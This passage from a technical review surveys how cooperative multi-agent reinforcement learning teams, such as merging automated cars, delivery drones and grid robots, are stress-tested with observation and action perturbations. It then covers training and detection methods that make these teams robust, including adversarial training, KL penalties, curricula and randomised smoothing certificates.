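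There were 13 kinds of disturbance. Six affected observations: random noise, an attack that chose the most harmful change at each step, and a trained adversary, each applied either to all agents with a budget of 0.1 or to one agent with a budget of 0.2. Another six affected actions in the same ways. The last changed the environment, such as an object's mass. Each policy had 27 scores, from one undisturbed test, 13 robustness tests and 13 recovery tests. Multiplying by 18 tasks, 34 variants of the training settings and five random seeds gives 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors.

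**Good cooperation predicts robustness only under mild disturbance.** Teams that scored higher in undisturbed tests also tended to score higher under small disturbances and to recover better. This relationship, and the one between robustness and recovery, weakened steadily as disturbances became more severe. For driving, this suggests that a high score in an undisturbed simulator is some evidence that a team can handle ordinary sensor noise, but very little evidence that it can handle a spoofed receiver.

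**Robustness to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of robustness to another.** Scores under different kinds of observation error tended to rise and fall together, but they were much less related to scores under action errors or changes in the environment. Robustness to small errors affecting every agent was also a poor predictor of robustness to a larger error affecting one agent, though the evidence for this second result is weaker (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001 for the first). MADDPG was more robust to wrong actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to wrong observations. The researchers attribute this to MADDPG adding noise to its actions throughout training, whereas the other two become more deterministic as they improve.

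One of their supporting examples is doubtful. They cite EIR-MAPPO, a method trained to withstand teammates' wrong actions, as still vulnerable to observation errors. But in the experiments in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), EIR-MAPPO stayed robust to observation errors that were absent from its training. RMAAC, the equilibrium-seeking algorithm from the previous section, also withstood observation errors but failed under action errors.

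The merge example suggests a reason for this asymmetry. C's wrong observation can hurt A only through C's actions. If A has learned to cope with a badly behaved C, the cause hardly matters. Training against observation errors teaches C to keep choosing the right action, but gives A less practice at coping when C fails.

Training settings had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Choosing the best settings for each task raised undisturbed performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and recovery by 60%. Several individual results contradict standard practice.

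*Early stopping* helped consistently. Here it means testing the policy regularly during training and keeping the version with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and recovery, instead of the last version. Some of the gain comes from the selection itself, since choosing by a score tends to raise that score. But the result also shows that robustness can keep changing after ordinary performance has levelled off, which a developer who watches only the reward won't notice.

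Giving the critic a higher learning rate than the policy also helped, because the policy then changes slowly enough for the critic's estimates to track it. Many common codebases use the same learning rate for both.

*Parameter sharing*, which produces a shared policy, often reduced all three scores. It made it harder for agents to learn different roles, particularly in the traffic and voltage tasks, where different locations need different strategies. Li and colleagues also argue that it leaves a team more vulnerable when some of its members are disturbed. However, a follow-up analysis of how the settings interact favoured sharing for agents of the same type, and they ultimately recommend using it for identical agents and avoiding it for different ones. Automated cars on a motorway could fall into either group, because they have the same controls, but a car on the ramp and a car making room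 for it have different jobs.

Leaky ReLU, an activation function that keeps a small signal where standard ReLU outputs zero, worked better than standard ReLU. Results were worse with generalised advantage estimation, a standard technique that smooths estimates of how good each action was, and with PopArt, another standard technique, which rescales the critic's targets. Both techniques helped in additional tests on a set of simulated robot tasks, so their effect may depend on the kind of reward.

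All three algorithms use policy gradients, so the findings may not extend to value-based algorithms such as QMIX. The study mostly changed one setting at a time and cautions that the trends may not hold in every task. None of the 18 tasks is a merge in mixed traffic.

### Critical agents and the meaning of "worst case"

Lin and colleagues decided in advance which agent to attack. To learn how badly a team can fail, a tester also has to find out which agents matter most, and when.

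In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) reselect the victims at every step. Their search keeps 400 candidate combinations of victims and harmful actions, scores them with a learned estimate of the team's return, and repeatedly recombines them to look for combinations with a lower estimated return. They then perturb the chosen victims' observations to induce the harmful actions.

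In large teams, the main obstacle to finding the most damaging group of agents to attack is the number of possible groups. There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to pick 100 agents out of 1,000. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case exactly. Their approximate method found a more damaging group than the alternatives did in 17 of 18 tasks. Their attacker interferes with agents' actions instead of their observations, but choosing which agents to attack poses the same difficulty.

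Testing agents one at a time can miss failures that occur only when several agents are lost together. If either agent B or agent C could make room for agent A to merge, losing one of them may have little effect, but losing both would prevent the merge.

These difficulties affect how to read any reported "worst case". An experiment can report only the lowest return that its search found, so

$$\text{true worst-case return} \;\le\; \text{lowest return found}$$

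A high reported figure can therefore mean that the policy is robust or that the search was poor. Zhou and Liu's results show how much the choice of search can change the figure. The table gives the win rates of one QMIX team of eight StarCraft units under different searches. Each search perturbed two of the units with a budget of 0.1.

| Search for harmful perturbations | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 90% |
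| Random noise | 94% |
| Adversary trained with MAPPO | 81% |
| One-step attack on each victim's own choice | 13% |
| Trained adversary that picks harmful actions first | 10% |
| Search for critical agents | 0% |

A tester who used only the MAPPO adversary could have reported a worst-case win rate of 81% for a team that lost every game under a better search. Zhou and Liu explain that this adversary has to invent complete false observations for the agents, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with team size. The results of the merging study by Shi and colleagues may also understate the worst case, because they come from a trained adversary.

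Each win rate comes from only 32 games, so the apparent benefit of random noise is a difference of about one game. Zero wins in 32 games is also compatible with a true win rate of several per cent. Chance cannot explain the large gaps in the table.

No single search is always best. When Zhou and Liu attacked one unit of a smaller team trained with a different algorithm, the one-step attack reduced the win rate to 45%, while the critical-agent search reduced it to 52%. A sensible test runs several searches and reports the lowest result, the budget and the computing effort. Comparing policies takes particular care because a training method can make harmful perturbations harder to find without making them less harmful.

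*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves, for a related problem, that experience cannot replace the search. In its model, a hidden attacker overwrites some agents' actions, and the team sees only its planned actions, the rewards and the resulting states. The *response gap* is the difference between the return under the actual attack and the return under the worst possible attack. The proof constructs two situations that produce identical records under the same attack, so no learning method can tell them apart. In at least one of them, the team keeps choosing a policy that is insecure against the worst attack, even though its returns under the actual attack look good.

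The theorem concerns overwritten actions, but the difficulty seems to apply equally to observations. A fleet exposed only to random sensor noise has learned little about the effects of a well-chosen perturbation.

### Failures without a wrong observation

Teams can also miscoordinate when every observation is accurate. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for such cases by comparing the return each agent predicts. Agents that share a reward should predict roughly the same return from a given situation. If one agent's network predicts 100 and another's predicts 20, at least one is badly wrong, and the agents' plans may not fit together.

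Their method, DisQ, adds up the differences between every pair of agents' estimates:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| \max_a Q_i(o_i,a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j,a) \right|$$

where Q is an agent's estimate of the return from taking action a. DisQ computes this for a possible starting state and runs the episode only if D exceeds a threshold, normally set so that about one start in ten qualifies. The calculation requires no simulation, so it saves most of the cost of testing.

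The clearest benefit came in a game where one agent tells another where to go and each has its own network. Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in about the bottom 5% of randomly chosen tests. Searching for bad starting positions with a genetic algorithm raised the failure rate to 10.8%, filtering random starts with DisQ raised it to 11.4%, and combining the two raised it to 22.7%. The combination found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000.

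DisQ did not help everywhere. In a zombie-fighting game, the agents' starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward, so choosing starts carefully made no difference. In three-agent Simple Spread with a shared network, filtering random starts actually reduced the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4%.

Many disagreements also appear too late for a check at the start to catch. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 22% of failures had a large disagreement at the start, 60% developed one only during the episode, and 18% never had one. Monitoring disagreement throughout the episode could catch more failures, but it would raise many false alarms, because 38% of successful episodes crossed the threshold at some point.

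With a shared network, monitoring gave no useful signal. The monitored value crossed the threshold in 26% of failures and 25% of other episodes. The copies pass different observations through identical weights, so their outputs can match and still be wrong.

The bottom 5% of rewards also includes episodes in which one agent simply played badly. With separate networks, collisions occurred in 48% of the Simple Spread failures and 22% of the other episodes, so collisions and low rewards overlap only partly.

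The method doesn't transfer directly to the algorithms most common in driving research. MAPPO usually has one critic for the whole team, so there are no separate estimates to compare. Gross and colleagues say the method would need a different measure of disagreement for MADDPG, because MADDPG's critics score joint actions.

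## Training policies to withstand perturbed observations

Developers can expose policies to wrong observations during training so that similar errors do less harm on the road. The methods described here change only the training, so the car still runs an ordinary network on its observations without checking whether they are accurate.

Adding random noise to observations during training takes the least computation, but random noise rarely produces the harmful errors. The StarCraft team that won 94% of its games under random noise lost every game when an effective search chose the errors. A training method therefore has to either find the harmful errors or limit their effect without finding them.

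### Training against a learned adversary

RMA3C, the algorithm that Han and colleagues built to find their robust agent policy, trains an opponent alongside the team. Each agent has a policy network with weights θ and an adversary network with weights ω. If J(θ, ω) is the return averaged over the starting states, the policies change their weights to raise J and the adversaries change theirs to lower it:

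$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega), \qquad \omega \leftarrow \omega - \eta_\omega \nabla_\omega J(\theta,\omega)$$

A training step works as follows.

1. Each adversary network takes the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm cuts back to the budget.
2. Each policy picks an action based on its own perturbed state, with some random exploration.
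3. The simulator carries out the joint action, and the algorithm stores the true state, the actions, the reward and the next state.
4. The critic learns from a batch of stored steps.
5. Policies and adversaries update in opposite directions, using the critic's estimates. The adversaries learn at a tenth of the policies' rate.

Han and colleagues tested RMA3C in four small two-dimensional worlds. Cooperative navigation is the Simple Spread task from the previous section, with three agents and three landmarks. In exchange target, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other one knows. Keep-away and physical deception add an opposing player. The researchers compared RMA3C with MADDPG, MAPPO (in the first two tasks only) and M3DDPG, a version of MADDPG that prepares each agent for the worst actions of the others. All of them trained under the kind of perturbation they later faced,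 with a budget of 1 on each value. The table gives average test rewards over 2,000 episodes, and higher is better.

| Task | Random noise: best other algorithm | Random noise: RMA3C | Trained adversary: best other algorithm | Trained adversary: RMA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −479.0 | −390.2 | −515.9 | −400.8 |
| Exchange target | −54.4 | −46.2 | −70.7 | −50.2 |
| Keep-away | −11.2 | −9.0 | −13.5 | −9.6 |
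| Physical deception | 1.3 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 1.2 |

In cooperative navigation, RMA3C under random noise did about as well as an ordinary MADDPG team with perfect observations (−388.6). In exchange target, RMA3C led the best other algorithm by 15% and 29%. The paper's headline leads of 47% and 54% are over MAPPO, which did worst in that task.

RMA3C's lead over MAPPO also shrank as the team grew, from 30% with three agents to 1.4% with six. With six agents in cooperative navigation, RMA3C scored −3,079 against the trained adversary and MAPPO scored −3,122.

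Han and colleagues trained the adversary against RMA3C's policies, then used it against the other algorithms too. Training a new adversary against each finished policy would probably have lowered the performance of every algorithm further, including RMA3C.

Training can also fail to converge. In the simple contest J = θω, the equilibrium is at zero, but each simultaneous update with step size η multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the two sides are 64% further from equilibrium after 100 updates. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their optimiser is not guaranteed to converge. Their method also requires an extra network for every agent.

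RMAAC, from He and colleagues, has a similar structure but aims for an equilibrium. Its critic q takes the adversaries' choices b as an additional input. Each policy follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\, q_i(s,a,b)\; \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid \tilde{s}_i) \right]$$

so training judges an action by its effect in the true state s, but adjusts how the policy responds to the false state that prompted it. The adversary's gradient has an extra term for how a small change in the perturbation would change the agent's action.

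Against its own trained adversaries, RMAAC earned the highest average reward in every test except keep-away with one of the two types of noise. This comparison is easier to win than the one for RMA3C, because the other algorithms, MADDPG and M3DDPG, are not designed for observation errors. With accurate observations, RMAAC was best in only one of the five standard tasks, which He and colleagues regard as the usual trade-off of preparing for the worst case.

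Giving each policy the three previous observations as well as the current one raised RMAAC's average reward in all five tasks. The gain was clear in physical deception (from 5.71 to 7.72) but within the run-to-run variation in cooperative communication (from −54.75 to −52.83). A short history of observations is easy to add to a merging car's policy.

### Penalising changes of action

A second approach trains the policy to choose nearly the same actions when its observation shifts a little. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of action probabilities:

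$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose a car brakes 90% of the time and cruises 10% of the time when its observation is accurate. If a perturbation changes these probabilities to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04. If it changes them to 50% each, the divergence is 0.37, about ten times as large.

Training adds a penalty for the largest divergence within the budget:

$$L(\theta) = L_{PPO}(\theta) + \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

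where κ sets the weight of the penalty.

1. The team drives with accurate observations and records what happens.
2. For each recorded observation, a search looks for the perturbation δ that changes the action probabilities most. It usually takes a few steps along the gradient.
3. The update treats the probabilities at the accurate observation as a fixed target and pulls the probabilities at the perturbed one toward them.
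4. The ordinary PPO loss continues to reward good driving in the same update.

Reducing the divergence with this penalty also tightens the performance bound from Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The bound depends on total variation distance, which is at most √(D_KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. Most of the added computation comes from the search. With five gradient steps, each update needs five additional forward and backward passes through the network.

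*RoMFAC* (Zhou and Liu, 2022) was an early method for training large teams of agents to withstand perturbed observations. It adds a loss term that penalises differences between an agent's actions in accurate and perturbed states. It builds on a mean-field method, in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of its neighbours rather than to each one separately. ERNIE, another multi-agent method, uses *adversarial regularisation*, which also penalises the change in a policy's output under the worst small perturbation.

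A policy that always takes the same action satisfies the penalty perfectly. The driving reward has to prevent this, and κ sets the balance between the two. If a car wrongly accelerates on an accurate observation, the penalty teaches it to accelerate on nearby observations too. The penalty also makes driving worse where a difference of a few metres should change the action.

#### Three cars at a junction

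*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) applied the penalty to driving. Its algorithm, R-CCMARL, controls three cars in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. All three cars use the same policy, which takes a small camera image, five numbers such as speed and steering angle, and features sent by the other cars. In one scene, at a T-junction, car 1 goes straight while cars 2 and 3 turn left across each other's paths. A second scene is a four-way junction with seven more vehicles driven by the simulator's autopilot.

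R-CCMARL also trains a network to predict long-term collision risk. For any two cars, the risk is the time both would be in the area where their paths cross, divided by the time at least one would be there. If one car is there from second 2 to second 4 and the other from second 3 to second 5, the risk is 1/3. Training combines the ordinary return, this risk, the square root of half the KL divergence, and constraints on perturbation size and safety. Each update adjusts the policy, then the weights on the two constraints.

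The attack altered only the camera image, using 20 gradient steps to push the car toward full throttle and wrong steering. It was designed to cause crashes directly, whereas Shi and colleagues designed their adversary to produce a low reward. The table gives the percentage of 50 episodes in which each car reached its goal.

| Scene and method | No attack (cars 1, 2, 3) | All cars attacked (cars 1, 2, 3) |
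|---|---|---|
| T-junction, MAPPO | 100, 66, 78 | 40, 0, 0 |
| T-junction, risk prediction only | 100, 92, 98 | 78, 8, 70 |
| T-junction, R-CCMARL | 100, 94, 100 | 90, 78, 84 |
| Four-way junction, ERNIE | 81, 74, 68 | 30, 18, 24 |
| Four-way junction, R-CCMARL | 80, 76, 80 | 56, 58, 42 |

The middle T-junction row shows that risk prediction without any training against perturbations gave cars 1 and 3 most of the improvement they got from the full method. Car 2 succeeded only with the full method. Because the full method adds the KL penalty and the constraints together, the experiment doesn't show which of them made the difference for car 2.

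Attacking one car also lowered the other cars' success rates. When Wang and colleagues attacked only car 2 in the MAPPO team, car 3's success rate fell from 78% to 40%, even though its own camera image was accurate. R-CCMARL kept car 3's success rate at 90% in the same test.

The comparison with ERNIE needs some caution because Wang and colleagues put ERNIE's training method into their own network instead of testing it as its developers designed it. The tables also seem to contain a copying error, since three risk values for the T-junction reappear unchanged for the four-way junction. The gap between the two methods when all cars are attacked is too large for that to matter much, but smaller differences deserve little weight. Even the better method failed in about half of the attacked runs at the four-way junction, so it is far from safe to deploy.

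### Estimating the worst case without an attack

A search for harmful perturbations takes time and may miss them. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) avoid it in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, which adds a second critic that estimates the worst-case return directly. Because a wrong observation does harm only through the action it causes, training needs to know which actions the policy could be tricked into, but not which perturbation would cause each of them. If A_ε(s) is the set of actions that the policy might pick for some observation within the budget of s, the worst-case value satisfies

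$$Q_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_\varepsilon(s')} Q_w(s',a')\Big]$$

For the next state, this critic uses the most damaging action that any permitted observation could make the policy choose, whereas an ordinary critic would use the action the policy normally chooses.

1. Training takes a recorded step from s to s′.
2. It calculates upper and lower limits on the network's outputs for all observations within the budget of s′. Any action that could come out on top within those limits goes into the set.
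3. It moves the worst-case critic's estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the worst action in the set.
4. It updates the policy to raise both the ordinary estimate and the worst-case estimate.

Suppose that, for a merging car, yielding has a value of 8, cruising 5 and accelerating −50. If perturbations can only make the policy switch between yielding and cruising, the worst-case value is 5. If they can also make it accelerate, the worst-case value is −50, and training pushes the policy strongly away from that action. Unlike a plain KL penalty, this worst-case estimate distinguishes harmless changes of action from dangerous ones.

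This method requires a second critic and a calculation of the limits, but no simulated attacks. Its main weakness is that the limits can be too loose. A standard way to calculate them passes a range for every input through the network, and the ranges tend to widen with each layer. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, rejected this technique because the ranges are too loose for a small image-processing network like the one in that study. Loose limits include actions that no permitted observation can cause, which makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

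The calculation is harder for teams because each member can receive a different false observation. If each agent has five actions, the calculation must check at most five for a single agent but up to 625 combinations for a team of four.

#### Drones with unreliable positioning

Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, replace the search with a formula. They train small delivery drones to keep apart on two routes of about 10 km that first cross and later merge. Each drone follows its route and chooses once a second whether to slow down, keep its speed or speed up, in steps of 2.57 m/s. Drones broadcast positions from their own satellite receivers, so bad reception corrupts both a drone's estimate of its own position and the positions it receives from its neighbours. Zongo and colleagues cite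 errors of 10 to 60 m among tall buildings and success rates of 5 to 40% for spoofing attacks in field tests.

In their model, each observation is accurate with probability 1 − R. With probability R, an adversary replaces it with one in which every entry k may be wrong by up to κ_k. The adversary chooses the observation with the lowest estimated value V. For small errors, V is close to a straight line in each entry, so

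$$V(\tilde{S}) \approx V(S) + \sum_k \frac{\partial V}{\partial S_k}\,(\tilde{S}_k - S_k)$$

Each term can be minimised separately, by moving the entry as far as allowed in the direction that lowers V:

$$\tilde{S}_k^{*} = S_k - \kappa_k\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial S_k}\right), \qquad \min V \approx V(S) - \sum_k \kappa_k \left|\frac{\partial V}{\partial S_k}\right|$$

If the critic's value estimate V rises by 0.02 for every extra metre of separation, and the separation may be wrong by 30 m, an error in that entry alone can lower the estimate by 0.6. A single gradient of the critic gives the perturbation for every entry, so computation grows only linearly with the number of entries in the observation.

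Zongo and colleagues prove that the approximation error is at most (L/2)‖κ‖², where L limits how quickly the slope of V can change. Doubling the permitted errors therefore quadruples the bound. For piecewise-linear networks such as their critic, the approximation is exact within a single piece, but no finite L exists where two pieces meet, so a weaker bound applies there.

Training then combines the formula with PPO and a KL penalty between the accurate and perturbed observations. With this penalty, the bound on lost performance grows at most linearly with R. In a dense traffic simulation, the trained drones had almost no collisions when up to 35% of observations were corrupted, and they outperformed drones trained without perturbations.

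The formula solves the modelled problem, but the model is questionable because it values the false observation as if it were the drone's real situation. The adversary therefore selects observations that look bad, such as a neighbour that seems too close. The opposite error, in which a close neighbour appears far away, is often more dangerous, but this adversary would not select it because it looks good. The KL penalty may still help, since a policy that reacts little to errors in one direction will often react little to errors in the other.

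The model also corrupts each observation independently. Even at R = 0.35, the chance that five observations in a row are all corrupted is only about 1 in 190, and a wrong speed command that the drone reverses a second later shifts it by less than 3 m. A spoofed receiver could report false positions for minutes, so the result is stronger evidence about intermittent errors than about persistent ones.

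### Raising the difficulty and choosing the moment

A policy that faces the strongest perturbations from the start may never learn to drive. If its observations tell it almost nothing useful, it does best to ignore them, for example by always waiting on the ramp. A *curriculum* avoids this by starting with accurate observations and gradually raising the budget. The simplest schedule is

$$\varepsilon(n) = \varepsilon_{max}\,\min\left(1, \frac{n}{N}\right)$$

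where n counts training updates and N is the update at which the budget reaches its full size. At each update, training sets the current budget, perturbs the observations within it, and then adjusts the policy as usual. The schedule itself costs almost nothing. It breaks down if N is too small for the policy to learn the task first, or so large that the policy gets little practice at full strength. Some accurate observations should also remain in the mix until the end, or normal driving may suffer.

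Lin, Nie and Hou (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments*, trained automated vehicles to merge from an on-ramp onto a multi-lane motorway shared with human drivers. Their algorithm, CA-MAPPO, trains MAPPO on adversarial observations with a curriculum that increases the noise as training proceeds. In tests without noise and at several noise levels, CA-MAPPO succeeded in more than 70% of merges and reached average speeds of up to about 19 m/s. It clearly outperformed MAPPO and MAACKTR, an algorithm that limits the size of each policy update differently from MAPPO. This is the most direct evidence that such training helps in mixed traffic, but up to three in ten merges still failed, which would be unacceptable on a real road.

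*Criticality-aware training* changes when the errors occur. Most moments in a drive are forgiving, and an adversary that attacks at every step wastes most of its effort on them. It also produces unrealistic training data in which no observation is ever accurate. A sparse adversary may strike only a few times per episode, so it has to find the moments that matter. A simple measure of how critical a state is compares the best and the worst action:

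$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

On an open road, the best action might have a value of 98 and the worst 97, so a wrong choice hardly matters. At the end of a ramp, the values might be 95 and 20, so a wrong choice matters much more.

Training then alternates between the adversary and the car. The adversary learns when to attack and which error to cause. It helps to learn these separately, because there are more than seven million ways to place five attacks in 64 steps. The adversary's reward can count only collisions, while the car's also covers speed and comfort, so the adversary isn't rewarded for making the car brake unnecessarily. The car then learns from both accurate and attacked steps. Attacked steps are scarce, so training stores them separately and samples them more often than uniform sampling would.

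The scarcity of attacks is also the main weakness. If the adversary never attacks at a dangerous type of moment, the car gets no practice at it. A critic trained mostly on successful merges may be very inaccurate about what makes a merge fail, so the adversary may attack at the wrong moments. Rare attacks also don't prepare the car for a constant bias in its observations.

### Four robots on a grid

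Ahmed combined several of these methods in a setting small enough to compare them step by step. Four robots cross an 8×8 grid with obstacles on about a tenth of the cells, and each has to reach its own goal within 64 moves. A robot can wait or move in four directions. It observes the 5×5 cells around it in three binary layers marking obstacles, other robots and a hint toward the goal. All four robots run the same network. Success is the share of robots that reach their goals.

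Each of the 21 attack settings was tested in 30 episodes. Ten used gradients to find changes to a robot's observations that would make it abandon its normal action. These attacks took either one large step or ten small ones, and each version was tested at five budgets. The other eleven added random noise, randomly flipped entries, or removed whole layers.

The first robust policy, Adv-PPO, continues from an ordinary PPO policy.

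1. The team collects episodes with accurate observations.
2. Training perturbs about 30% of the observations in each batch, using attacks calculated against a frozen copy of the original policy.
3. It adds the worst-case KL penalty, found in five gradient steps with a budget of 0.15. The penalty starts at zero and rises to its full weight during the first fifth of training.
4. It adds a cheaper KL penalty for small random perturbations.
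5. Every four rounds, it tests the policy under attack, and at the end it keeps the version with the best score in these tests.

The frozen copy matters because when the attacks followed the current policy instead, the policy became almost deterministic within a few rounds and stopped exploring. This is a practical example of the instability that a learned adversary can cause.

The second policy, Adv-PPO+MACER, starts from the best version of the first and trains for another 50,000 steps with an extra term. This term rewards the policy for choosing the same action by a wide margin across several copies of each observation with random noise added. It helped at a weight of 0.05, but at 0.30 or above the policy again stopped exploring.

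The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is the *certified radius*, explained below.

| Policy | No attack | Average of 21 attacks | Worst attack | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 0.141 |
| MACER added afterwards to plain PPO | 59.2 | 65.0 | 8.3 | 0.183 |
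| MACER added afterwards to Adv-PPO | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 | 0.207 |

Both robust policies kept nearly all of their normal performance. The rates of 95.8% and 96.7% differ by one robot, 115 versus 116 out of 120 (30 episodes with four robots each). Most of the improvement came from Adv-PPO. The extra MACER training raised the average under attack by only 2.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.9), though it helped more in the worst setting. Three repeats of the MACER training gave worst-case rates of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. All three started from the same Adv-PPO policy, so they do not measure how much the Adv-PPO training varies.

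The last two rows show policies trained differently, by imitating a finished policy while keeping their actions stable under noise. Their slightly different actions soon led them into situations the original policy had never encountered, where they had nothing to imitate. Normal success fell below 60%, although these policies had the largest certified radii. Adv-PPO+MACER avoids this problem because it calculates the extra term on the situations its own actions lead to.

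#### Why 2.5% is not the true worst case

Ahmed attributes the 2.5% result to the one-step attack with a budget of 0.20. But the plain policy kept a success rate of 72.5% under the ten-step attack with the same budget, even when the search ran from five random starting points per episode and only the worst result counted. The ten-step attack can reach every perturbation that the one-step attack can, so a thorough search should do at least comparable damage. Either the ten-step search was not thorough or Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to the wrong attack.

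Part of the gap may arise because both attacks search for changes that make a robot abandon its normal action, rather than changes that make the team fail. A crude attack that pushes every robot the same way could jam the grid more reliably than a precise one that causes varied mistakes.

The measured benefit of the training depends heavily on the attack. In the worst setting, Adv-PPO+MACER beats plain PPO by 75 points. Under the repeated ten-step attack, it leads by 10 points at a budget of 0.20 (82.5% against 72.5%) and by 33 points at 0.30 (75.8% against 42.5%). The three policies rank in the same order each time, which supports the claim that the training helps. Ahmed does not claim that the absolute figures are the true worst case. The final version was also selected by testing under the same two gradient attacks, so an unfamiliar attack might do more damage.

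The setting also makes the gradient attacks somewhat artificial. True entries are always 0 or 1, so rounding each one to the nearer value would undo any perturbation below 0.5. Ahmed allowed no such step between the sensor and the policy, to isolate the effect of training. Rounding would not repair flipped entries or missing layers, and it has no equivalent for a car's observations, where distances and speeds can take any value. If a car observes D 3 m ahead of its true position, the wrong distance is still plausible.

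### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

The certified radius comes from *randomised smoothing*, which turns a policy into a steadier one by taking a vote. For each observation, the smoothed policy adds random Gaussian noise many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and takes the action that comes up most often. If that action wins a share p of the votes, the guaranteed radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

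where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.10, a share of 92% gives a radius of about 0.14. No perturbation with a total length below R, whether from a fault or the cleverest attacker, can change the winning action. This is a mathematical guarantee, so unlike an attack test it does not depend on how well anyone searched.

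It is narrower than it looks, however, for several reasons.

The certificate covers only small errors. A perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so changing all 75 entries of a grid robot's observation by 0.20 gives a length of 1.73. A radius of 0.141 allows a change of only 0.016 in every entry, about a twelfth as much. With this amount of noise, 500 votes, and Ahmed's requirement of 99.9% confidence, even a policy that chose the same action in every vote would have had a radius of about 0.22, so no policy could have been certified for the budgets in the attack tests.

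The guarantee applies to the smoothed policy, not to the robots in the table, which act on a single run of the network without a vote. Adding the vote reduced normal success to about 65% for all the policies, so Ahmed used the radius only to compare how steady they are.

A certificate shows that an action is stable, but the action can still be wrong. A robot that always waits has the largest possible certified radius and never reaches its goal. This is how the two imitating policies could have the best certificates and the worst performance. For a car, a certified decision to accelerate into an occupied gap would still cause a crash.

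**It concerns one observation at a time.** The reported radius is an average over 1,500 observations, so some of them may have a radius close to zero. This happens where the policy is about to switch from one action to another, such as when a car commits to a gap. To guarantee a whole manoeuvre, every car would need a large enough radius at every step. Small risks also add up over a run, as they do for wrong actions. Four robots need 256 certificates over 64 moves, and if each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 23%.

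## Detecting and repairing faulty observations while driving

Besides training policies to tolerate wrong observations, developers can add a check that detects faulty observations while the car is driving and estimates the true values. If the check is reliable, the car can drive normally when its observations are accurate, rather than cautiously all the time.

### Two signs of a fault

Faults can show up as breaks in *continuity*, because real cars do not jump. A car can predict where a neighbour should be from its last position and speed, then compare the prediction with the new reading. The difference is the *residual*. If readings arrive every Δt seconds and no car can brake or accelerate harder than a_max, an accurate reading satisfies

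$$|\tilde{x}_t - (x_{t-1} + v_{t-1}\,\Delta t)| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_{max}\, \Delta t^2$$

plus an allowance for sensor noise. Braking at 8 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road, moves a car only 4 cm from its predicted position in a tenth of a second, but 4 m in a full second. A detector with ten readings a second can therefore flag a 3 m jump at once. With one reading a second, the same jump could be real braking.

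Faults can also be detected when observers disagree. If car A places the human-driven car D 26 m ahead, while reports from B and C put it 20 m ahead, A's reading is probably wrong, even if it has changed smoothly over time. Comparing observers can expose a persistent bias that a continuity check alone would miss, but it requires several observers that can see D and whose errors are independent. A badly placed correction station could shift all three estimates by the same amount, and they would still agree.

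### A network that learns what normal motion looks like

OFT-MARL, Shi and colleagues' method for merging four automated cars, relies on continuity. One of their test runs shows the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. Car 4 misread car 2 as further back and slower than it was, and braked to avoid a collision that was not going to happen. Cars 1 and 3 then braked in turn, and the last car reached the merging point far behind car 2. When car 4 instead misread car 2 as further ahead and faster, the two collided two steps later.

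OFT-MARL trains a fault-injecting agent alongside the cars:

1. The simulator randomly picks a car that will receive a faulty observation and the neighbour it will misread.
2. The fault-injecting agent, which has every car's true observation, chooses the error in that neighbour's position and speed. Its reward is the cars' total reward with the sign reversed.
3. Each car feeds its observation into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step. For each neighbour, it outputs the probability of a fault and a corrected position and speed.
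4. The policy receives the original observation, the fault probabilities and the corrected values, and outputs an acceleration.

The simulator knows which observations are faulty and what the true values are, so the GRU can learn directly from the right answers. Its loss is

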